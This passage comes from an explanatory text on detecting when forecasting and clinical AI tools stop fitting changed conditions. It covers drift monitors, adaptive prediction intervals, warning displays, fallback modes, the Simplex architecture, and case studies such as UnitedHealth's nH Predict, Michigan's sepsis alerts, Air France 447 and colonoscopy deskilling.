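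UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is accused of doing the second of these. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compared patients with records of earlier ones to forecast how long they would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the public insurance for older Americans. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. It reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's forecasts, and that the company later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

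If the program forecasts a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. No forecast of an individual's recovery is nearly that accurate. If the target applied to the average of an employee's patients, shorter stays for others would have to offset one patient's long stay. Either way, an employee who extended a stay because a patient had caught an infection would move further from the target, even if the decision was clearly right.

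UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what the company pays for. It says the program is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be true, because a forecast with no formal role in a decision can still shape it if the people who prepare the decision have to stay close to the forecast.

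Families of patients sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement, and that patients who appealed against its refusals won more than 90% of the time. This figure is not the program's error rate, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to do so. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith. He did not decide whether the program had determined anyone's coverage.

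A target like the reported one would also make the evidence about the tool less reliable. If staff end stays close to the forecast date, recorded stays will be close to the forecasts. Anyone who compares the two will find small errors, and a program refitted on those records will learn to predict the same lengths again. If a new illness meant that patients needed an extra week to recover, the first signs might be appeals and return visits to hospital, while the program's accuracy figures remained excellent.

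## Detecting the change and warning the user

Each check of the shelves takes the shop's manager ten minutes, but software can compare forecasts with outcomes every week with almost no extra work. A monitor is a procedure that tracks a tool's errors or inputs and raises an alarm when the tool may no longer fit current conditions. The problems it can detect depend on its data. A shop knows within a week how much it sold, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and until then its monitor can check only the loan applications.

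### Monitors that use outcomes

The tracking signal, a common check in stock control, compares the sum of a tool's errors with their usual size:

tracking signal = sum of errors so far / mean absolute error.

The tracking signal is the running sum of forecast errors divided by the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction. While a forecast is sound, errors above and below it roughly cancel and the signal stays near zero. If the forecast is always too low, the errors add up until the signal passes a limit.

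In the shop, the mean absolute error before the closure was about 8 units. Suppose the formula keeps using that value, the forecast stays at 100, the sum of errors starts at zero in the week of the closure, and the alarm limit is 4 in either direction. If the shop records unmet demand, the first week's error is 40 and the signal is 40/8 = 5, so the alarm comes in week 1. If the till records only the 107 units sold, the error is 7 and the signal rises by 0.875 a week. It reaches 3.5 in week 4 and 4.4 in week 5, so the alarm comes in week 5. Those four extra weeks cost the shop about £350.

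This calculation leaves out random variation. If demand varies randomly around 140, the alarm comes in week 1 about 79% of the time and almost always by week 2. Software that also updates the mean absolute error reacts more slowly, because a large miss raises the bottom of the fraction as well as the top. If the newest error gets a weight of 0.2, the first miss raises the mean absolute error from 8 to 14.4. The signal is then only 2.8, so the alarm comes a week later.

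The tracking signal is prone to false alarms in stable times because random errors do not cancel exactly, and their sum drifts further from zero the longer it runs. With a limit of 4, the shop would get a false alarm about every 14 weeks. A limit of 8 would reduce this to about one a year and still catch the closure in week 2.

The cumulative-sum test deals with this problem by subtracting a small allowance every week and never letting the sum fall below zero. A common version is

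S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + error(t) / s − 0.5),

where S(t) is the sum in week t, s is the standard deviation, and the alarm comes when S reaches 5. A second sum with the sign of the errors reversed catches falls in demand. In ordinary weeks the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. After the closure, each week adds 40/10 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the alarm comes in week 2.

A one-week festival that lifts demand to 140 also adds 3.5 to the sum, which then shrinks by about half a point a week and usually raises no alarm. The test therefore requires a second week of evidence, as a sensible manager would. The tracking signal with a limit of 4 reacts the same way to the festival and the closure.

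The allowance delays the alarm when recorded sales understate demand. Recorded sales of 107 add only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a week, so the alarm takes 25 weeks to go off.

| Situation | Tracking signal, limit 4 | Cumulative-sum test, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand jumps to 140 and the shop records it | Alarm in week 1 | Alarm in week 2 |
| Demand jumps to 140 but the shop records only sales of 107 | Alarm in week 5 | Alarm in week 25 |
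| Demand rises by one unit every week | Alarm in week 8 | Alarm in week 15 |
| Nothing changes | False alarm about every 14 weeks | False alarm about every 9 years |

After an alarm, the shop still needs to find out when the change happened before it can decide which old data to discard. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) provides a method for estimating a range of likely dates without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The method's guarantee applies only if the alarm was correct.

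### Slow drift

The table's third row covers a case where the forecast stays at 100 while demand rises by one unit a week. By the time the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm, demand has reached 115.

A forecast that updates itself is harder to monitor. With exponential smoothing and a weight of 0.2, the forecast follows the rise but stays about five units behind it. That gap is half a standard deviation, which equals the allowance in the cumulative-sum test, so only random variation would set off the alarm. The tracking signal, however, rises by 5/8 a week and passes 4 after seven weeks.

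A monitor that compares each month with the month before can also miss gradual change. A rise of four units a month will look like noise every time, although demand grows by about 50 units in a year. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period avoids this, but somebody then has to decide when that period is out of date.

### Monitors without outcomes

When outcomes are missing or late, a monitor can compare new inputs with the training inputs. For a single input such as temperature, a standard method is to calculate the share of cases below each value in the old and new data, then find the largest gap between the two shares. For many inputs at once, developers can train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases left out of its training, the inputs have changed.

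Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) that a change in the inputs is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without outcomes. A test for input changes would not have helped the shop on the Monday after the closure, because the only inputs were past sales, which had not changed yet.

Input comparisons also flag harmless changes. The usual test for a single input raises an alarm at a gap of about 27 percentage points when it compares 50 old cases with 50 new ones, but a gap of two points is enough with 10,000 of each. A company with millions of customers could get an alarm every day, mostly for changes that would make no difference to its forecasts.

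Ginsberg and colleagues look for harmful shift, meaning a change in the inputs that may make the model less accurate. Their test, Detectron, trains new models to match the original on the training data but contradict it as often as possible on the new cases. The new models can do this when the new cases are very different from the training data, but when the cases are similar, they can hardly contradict the original without also getting the training data wrong.

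For example, the data from the ice-cream stall described earlier cover days between 10 and 25 °C. A model in which sales keep rising with the heat and a model in which customers stay at home above 30 °C can fit those data equally well. Their predictions match at 20 °C but differ at 40 °C, which is a sign that the training data do not determine which prediction is right at 40 °C.

Detectron gives more weight to correct answers on the training data than to disagreements on the new cases. With ten new cases, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as one correct training case, so even ten disagreements cannot outweigh a single training error. Some disagreement is normal, so the test then repeats the process on unused cases from the original data and raises an alarm only if the new cases produce clearly more disagreement.

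Detectron has to train new models for every check, which can be slow. It also needs the training data, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called D3M that avoids both problems. The model's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case, and software uses these to draw many alternative sets of predictions. Before the model goes into use, the software draws repeated samples of ordinary cases. For each sample, it records the highest rate at which any alternative set disagrees with the model's main predictions. In use, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is unusually high compared with those from the ordinary samples. If "unusually high" means the top 10%, about one ordinary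 batch in ten will cause a false alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to become less accurate. The table gives the share of batches in which three methods detected the problem. The output comparison, an older approach, checks for changes in the probabilities that the model assigns.

| New cases | Output comparison, 10 cases | Output comparison, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
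|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 13% | 46% | 24% | 82% | 38% | 69% |
| Photographs from a newly collected test set | 7% | 12% | 37% | 83% | 40% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 16% | 87% | 97% | 96% | 89% | 99% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron overall and needed much less data and computing once in use, but its results were less stable. On the heart patients, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital that installed it once could get a monitor much better or worse than average.

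### Harmless and harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test whether D3M would raise few alarms when a shift didn't harm a model's accuracy. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When they trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with more and more patients of other ages. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the shift.

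This is good evidence that a monitor can separate the two kinds of shift when the harm comes from unfamiliar inputs. But the mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs and the correct answers have changed. If a new treatment made ordinary-looking patients much more likely to survive, the alternative predictions could all agree with the model and be wrong.

For a planner, the harm from a forecast error also depends on the decision it affects. In the ordering example, a forecast that is too low costs the shop about twice as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The smoothed forecast that stays five units behind a slow rise adds less than £2 a week to the shop's costs. If the shop monitored the weekly cost of its errors instead of their size, it could ignore the slow rise and react sooner to a shortage than to a surplus. But it would also need to record unmet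 demand.

### Intervals that widen after misses

A tool can also respond to its errors by widening its prediction intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for adjusting conformal intervals:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

- α is the share of misses the user is willing to accept, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval.
- α(t) is the setting for period t. The interval is just wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, so a smaller α(t) gives a wider interval.
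- err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.
- γ is the step size, which controls how strongly the rule reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

With these values, a miss lowers the setting by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025. One miss cancels 19 hits, so the setting is steady when 5% of outcomes are misses.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, however the data change. After T periods, its distance from α is at most

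(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α(1) is the starting value. For the shop this comes to 191/T. After a year the limit is about 3.7, which says nothing, since a share of misses can never be more than 1 away from its target. To guarantee that the share is within five percentage points of its target, the shop would need about 3,800 weeks, or 73 years. Results are usually much better than this limit, but the guarantee is about the average over a long period. A tool that misses 50 times in 1,000 weeks has the right coverage even if all 50 misses come in a row after a jump.

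Suppose the shop's forecast stays at 100 and its record of past errors stays as it was before the closure. The interval starts at 19.6 units either side of the forecast and widens to about 22 after five misses and 30 after ten, while the typical error is 40. After the eleventh miss, α(t) falls below zero, and the rule gives an interval that includes every possible value. That lasts about ten weeks, until enough hits have raised α(t) again. The interval then narrows to about 37 units either side, and more often than not the next outcome falls outside it. In the long run, 95% of outcomes fall inside the intervals, but the manager never gets a useful one.

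A larger step size shortens the first stage. With γ = 0.05, the interval becomes unlimited after two misses. However, a single unlucky week in stable times would also widen the interval from about 20 units to 30.

This example is harsher than normal practice, in which the tool also updates its record of errors. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on share prices, using about five years of recent errors at a time. It kept coverage near 90% even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. But they measured coverage over 500 trading days, so ten consecutive misses after a sudden break would change that figure by only two percentage points.

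Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, note that a rule with a fixed step size can adapt too slowly after an abrupt change. Their new version runs the rule with several step sizes at once and favours those that have worked best recently. They also discuss an objection by Bastani and colleagues that the original rule may get its good average by alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow, as in the shop. Their tests suggest that the new version does not do this.

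More recent simulations include jumps as large as the shop's. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, found that after a jump of four standard deviations, coverage took 102 to 131 periods to return above 89%. They averaged coverage over the latest 100 periods, so early misses lowered the average for that long, and the intervals themselves probably recovered sooner. Coverage generally fell further when outcomes arrived late. A tool that forecasts 20 weeks ahead has already issued 20 forecasts by the time the first miss after a jump becomes known.

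Some newer methods adapt faster. In simulations for *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), one method kept coverage close to its target after a sudden shift, while others did less well. It still needs outcomes from after the shift to adjust, so the first interval after the shift is still unreliable.

### What warnings change

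A warning helps only if it changes what people do. People who know that a tool can be wrong often correct its forecasts, but they may not know which ones to correct. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied this in online experiments with predictions from an AI model. The predictions needed larger adjustments in cases that did not resemble the model's training data.

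Participants who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar. Suppose a forecast needs no correction in an ordinary week and 40 extra units in an unusual one. Someone who adds 15 units every week makes the ordinary forecasts 15 too high and leaves the unusual ones 25 too low. In the experiment, participants who saw both kinds ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one.

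The researchers then added a warning to cases with unusual inputs and an endorsement to cases with ordinary inputs. According to *Warnings and Endorsements*, the warning reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. The messages also helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

These improvements are large for such a simple message, and they suggest that people can adjust sensibly once they know which situations a tool's data cover. But the messages described only the inputs. The shop's inputs still look ordinary after the competitor closes, so the same system would show an endorsement next to a forecast that is 40 units too low.

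### Displays of uncertainty

A warning sorts cases into two groups, so it gives less detail than a stated probability, but less detail can lead to better decisions. In Hoong's randomised experiment with loan specialists, participants made better decisions when the AI's risk score was reduced to broad categories than when they saw the exact score. The cut-off came from a theoretical model of the decision. A cut-off that suits past borrowers may not suit new ones, so somebody would have to review it after conditions change.

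*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several displays in a study with 272 participants. Each participant made 40 judgements about whether a person in California earned more than $80,000, and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI model was right 80% of the time. One group worked without it, and the others saw its predictions with different amounts of information.

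One display used what the researchers call a self-assessing model. They trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes, and this model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Participants then saw how often the AI had been right about similar people. The second model was only 66% accurate at telling correct predictions from mistakes.

Participants without AI were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's prediction were right 79.0% of the time. Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made little difference (79.6%). Those who also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar people scored 81.5%. Only these two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and both did slightly better than the AI alone.

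The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the display was reassuring for four and cautious for the other four. The table shows how each display changed the odds of following the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it), compared with people who saw only the prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Display | AI correct | AI wrong, display reassuring | AI wrong, display cautious |
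|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |

Across all eight mistakes, neither display significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The better scores came mainly from people accepting more of its correct advice. This is worrying when conditions change, because a tool's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls. More of its mistakes would then come with a reassuring display, and people would be more likely to follow them. The self-assessing model has the same weakness, since it learned where the AI used to make mistakes.

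Language models often express uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such hedges in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The researchers chose where the hedges appeared, so the experiment shows how people react to hedges but not whether a real model hedges in the right places. A model whose training text ends before a shop's competitor closes has no information that would prompt it to hedge about the shop's sales. Hedging every answer would not help, because users could not tell doubtful answers from sound ones.

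### False alarms and silence

Too many false alarms can make it reasonable to ignore a monitor. If a real jump happens once in ten years, the tracking signal with a limit of 4 gives about 36 false alarms for every real one, so each alarm has less than a 3% chance of being real. Finding a real jump a week earlier saves the shop £87, so checking after an alarm saves about £2.40 on average, which is less than the £3 it costs in the manager's time. With the cumulative-sum test, nearly half of the alarms are real, so a check is clearly worthwhile.

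The number of false alarms grows with the number of products. A buyer responsible for 300 products would get about 21 false alarms a week from the tracking signal and two every three weeks from the cumulative-sum test. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, where checking small batches of patients finds problems sooner but produces noisier results and can lead to alert fatigue. A false alarm is also a bad prediction, and it can cause a direct loss if it leads someone to abandon a good forecast. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

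When a monitor raises no alarm, users may conclude that the forecast is sound, but how far that is justified depends on how many problems the monitor catches. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a harmful shift has occurred, and the monitor has D3M's average detection rates for photographs and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it checks ten cases and raises no alarm, the chance of a harmful shift falls only from 10% to 7%. With 50 cases, it falls to 3%. The absence of an alarm does not change the chance of a shift that the monitor cannot detect, such as the competitor's closure when the monitor checks only inputs.

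The evidence is mixed on whether people take the absence of a warning as approval. The omission errors described earlier, in which clinicians miss a problem because the system raised no alert, suggest that some do. But in the experiments on warnings and endorsements, participants apparently needed to see the approval in words to take it fully into account. Adding endorsements to the warnings reduced the remaining distance from the best prediction by about another fifth, even though the endorsements added no information. Every unusual case already carried a warning, so a case without one had to be ordinary.

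A plain statement of what the monitor has checked would be safer than no message or a green tick. On the Monday after the closure, the shop's order screen could display a note that recent sales look normal and that the software has no information about local competitors.

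## Fallback modes and the return of control to people

If an alarm goes off but the shop's manager has no other way to work out how much to buy, the order for the proposed 107 units will probably go out as usual. A fallback mode is a simpler or safer way of working that replaces the main tool when people can no longer trust it.

### The parts of a fallback

The shop has to decide what triggers the fallback, what then determines the order, what the screen shows the manager, and what must happen before it resumes using the main tool.

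An alarm from the monitor can trigger the fallback, but the manager should be able to start it too. A manager who has walked past the closed competitor can do so on the first Monday, whereas the cumulative-sum test needs about two weeks of data. The screen then has to display an explanation of the change, because an order looks the same whether it comes from a crude rule or a sophisticated model.

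The condition for returning to the tool needs the most care. Suppose demand has risen by 20 units and nobody has refitted the tool. Its old 95% interval still contains about 48% of outcomes, so a rule that required only one week inside the interval would bring the faulty tool back after one week almost half the time. If the shop requires four such weeks in a row, the faulty tool has only about a 5% chance of passing in the first four weeks, while a properly refitted tool has an 81% chance.

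During this trial, the tool can produce forecasts in the background while something else determines the orders. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests running a model silently in this way when a hospital introduces it in a new clinical setting. The same approach would work equally well when a tool is returning to service.

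### What can take over

The shop could use a simple forecast, such as last week's demand, or place a cautious fixed order. It could also withhold the tool's advice and let the manager choose the order quantity, while the software still counts the stock and sends the order. Under full manual control, the manager also counts the stock and sends the order.

The table compares average weekly costs after an alarm, using the earlier costs of £3 for each unit short and £1 for each unit left over. It assumes that the shop records true demand, demand has been at its current level for at least a week, and the manager's own forecasts are right on average with a standard deviation of 20 units. Manual control takes an extra half-hour, worth £9.

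| What determines the order | Demand has risen to 140 | False alarm, demand is still 100 | Demand has fallen to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old tool | £100 | £13 | £47 |
| Last week's demand plus a safety margin | £18 | £18 | £18 |
| A fixed order of 130 units | £33 | £30 | £70 |
| The manager, without advice | £25 | £25 | £25 |
| Full manual control | £34 | £34 | £34 |

The simple forecast performs best here, but it leaves out everything else the main tool has learned, such as the effect of seasons or prices. It also needs at least one week of data from the new conditions. If the shop records only sales, the order can rise by no more than the safety margin each week and takes about four weeks to catch up with demand.

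A fixed order needs no new data, so it works on the first Monday, but it ignores all information, including the manager's. The cautious order depends on whether a shortage or a surplus would do more harm. It would be large for a hospital's blood supply and probably small for a fishmonger.

Withholding advice makes the manager form an opinion. In the film experiments described earlier, people without AI were much more willing to admit that they didn't know, and a manager who admits this may phone a few customers before ordering. But if the manager is ill, no order goes out. The result also depends on the manager's skill. With a standard deviation of 30 units instead of 20, the average cost would be £38 a week, and the fixed order would be cheaper unless demand had fallen sharply.

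Manual control is the slowest option, but it still works when the fault lies in the stock count or the planning rule instead of the forecast.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers of control systems for vehicles and industrial plants have a well-developed method for switching to a fallback, called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but nobody has proved safe, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module switches between them. The complex controller may be a neural network or, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes, a human pilot.

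The method depends on the distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) makes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onward.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

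20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. At 30 metres from the obstacle the car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. At 50 metres its state is recoverable.

The decision module has to act before the car reaches the 40-metre boundary. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The complex controller might also accelerate during that time, at up to 3 metres per second squared, which would lengthen the stopping distance by another 1.2 metres. The module must therefore switch at just over 43 metres. At each check, the system goes through these steps:

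1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. The decision module works out whether the car would still be in a recoverable state at the next check.
3. If so, the car carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
4. Once the car is safe and stable, the decision module can return control to the complex controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

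The complex controller can make any mistake without causing a crash, provided that the other two components work and the engineers have calculated the boundary correctly, but either of these conditions can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fault in the operating system that crashes the simple controller or the decision module removes this protection.

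### Why forecasts are harder to protect

Finding the boundary is difficult even for vehicles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which applies Simplex to autonomous cars, calls the switching logic the key challenge because designers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. Its software calculates which positions the car could reach and switches to the safety controller if there is an obstacle in any of them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that designers' knowledge of the recoverable region limits how well they can design the switch.

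A forecasting tool may have no such region. Unlike a car's position, demand can jump suddenly, such as by 40 units between two Mondays. Without a maximum rate of change, nobody can calculate a margin like the 3.2 metres in the example. The simple forecast also lacks the guarantee that makes Simplex work. Brakes reliably stop a car, but last week's demand will be a bad forecast if conditions change again. Finally, a monitor that uses outcomes reacts only after a bad order has gone out, while the decision module acts before the car does anything dangerous.

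Planners can sometimes base a limit on how late they can still act instead of on the forecast. Suppose the supplier can deliver extra stock within two days, and the shop is confident that it will never sell more than 20 units a day. The shop can then avoid running out if it reorders while it still has at least 40 units. If it starts the week with 107 units and sells 20 a day, it reaches that limit on the fourth day, however wrong the forecast was. The rule still depends on the assumed maximum, because at 30 sales a day, 40 units would last less than a day and a half.

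This approach works only while the decision is reversible or someone can add to it in time. When Zillow stopped making offers, it still had to complete the purchases it had agreed to. A limit on the value of outstanding purchases would have reduced its possible losses, even without better price forecasts.

### How a hospital switched off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using the Epic Sepsis Model. The program scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

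In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, as COVID-19 arrived. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to each hospital's first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
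|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would raise the share of patients with an alert. But this cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, there would have been only 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients, or 14%.

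Nurses at Michigan reported that the model was raising too many alerts. The committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI systems had the authority to switch the model off, and did so between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. This was a case of withholding advice, since staff still had to watch for sepsis themselves.

The two accounts of the decision differ on the cause. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make it a case of concept shift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they did not measure the model's accuracy. They note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff and equipment are short. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both accounts, so they are not independent.

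The lack of accuracy figures is a bigger problem for restarting the model than for pausing it. Having more alerts than staff can handle is reason enough to switch them off, whether or not they are correct. But before restarting the model, the hospital would need to know how well it works for the new mix of patients, and neither paper gives a condition for restarting it. The pause may not have harmed patients much because, according to Wong and colleagues, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve outcomes.

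Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for other hospitals. Clinicians report when a model's output conflicts with their own judgement, and a committee investigates and tells them what it has done. The remedy depends on the cause. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when a hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers fixed this by changing how they prepared the model's inputs, so a long period of manual work would have been unnecessary.

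### Taking over when something is already wrong

Michigan's staff had recent practice at recognizing sepsis because the program had only advised them. People who supervise a more fully automated process may have less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that taking over requires the manual skill to control a process and the understanding to diagnose what has gone wrong. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. A planner can make the same mistake by ordering far too much after a shortage and far too little after the resulting surplus.

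Manual skills fade without use. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes the observation that an experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process "may now be an inexperienced one". Automation also tends to hand over control when something is wrong with the process and ordinary actions are no longer enough, so the operator needs more skill than usual after a period with less practice.

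The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example, although it involved flight control rather than forecasting, and the crew had seconds to react, while a planner often has days. DW reports that the Airbus A330 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and that all 228 people on board died. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the conclusions of the BEA, the French accident investigators. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to fly by hand.

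The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, and said a lack of training in high-altitude handling made the problem worse. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA as saying that over the next minute, confusion and the breakdown of teamwork "fed on each other" until the crew no longer understood the situation at all. In the last recorded data, the nose pointed 16 degrees up while the plane fell at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

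The copilots noticed that the plane had changed mode, but this was not enough for them to know what to do. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had practised it at high altitude.

The crew was not solely to blame. DW reports that Air France had earlier claimed that the stall alarm malfunctioned, and that a relative of two victims said the pilots had reacted to wrong information. The faulty airspeed readings disabled the autopilot and left the pilots without information they needed to fly in its place. A planner who takes over can face a milder form of this problem when sales records don't show the true demand.

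### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

Evidence from medicine suggests that performance without a tool may decline quickly, although the main study has serious weaknesses. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Afterwards the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

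The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

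The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

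Another reason for caution is that even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations (25.3%) than they had before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but a drop on days both with and without AI would also fit a change in patients or workload. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. In a published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating".

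A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

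| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last columns was statistically significant. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI system in the last phase, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. If the Polish result is real, it may therefore reflect a temporary habit of waiting for the marks on the screen rather than a lasting loss of skill.

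*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is plausible but not established, and even a clear result there would apply to spotting growths in images, which is a different skill from forecasting next month's demand. A temporary habit of relying on the tool could still harm a fallback as much as a lost skill would, because people have to work without the tool on the day it fails.

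### What people need in order to take over

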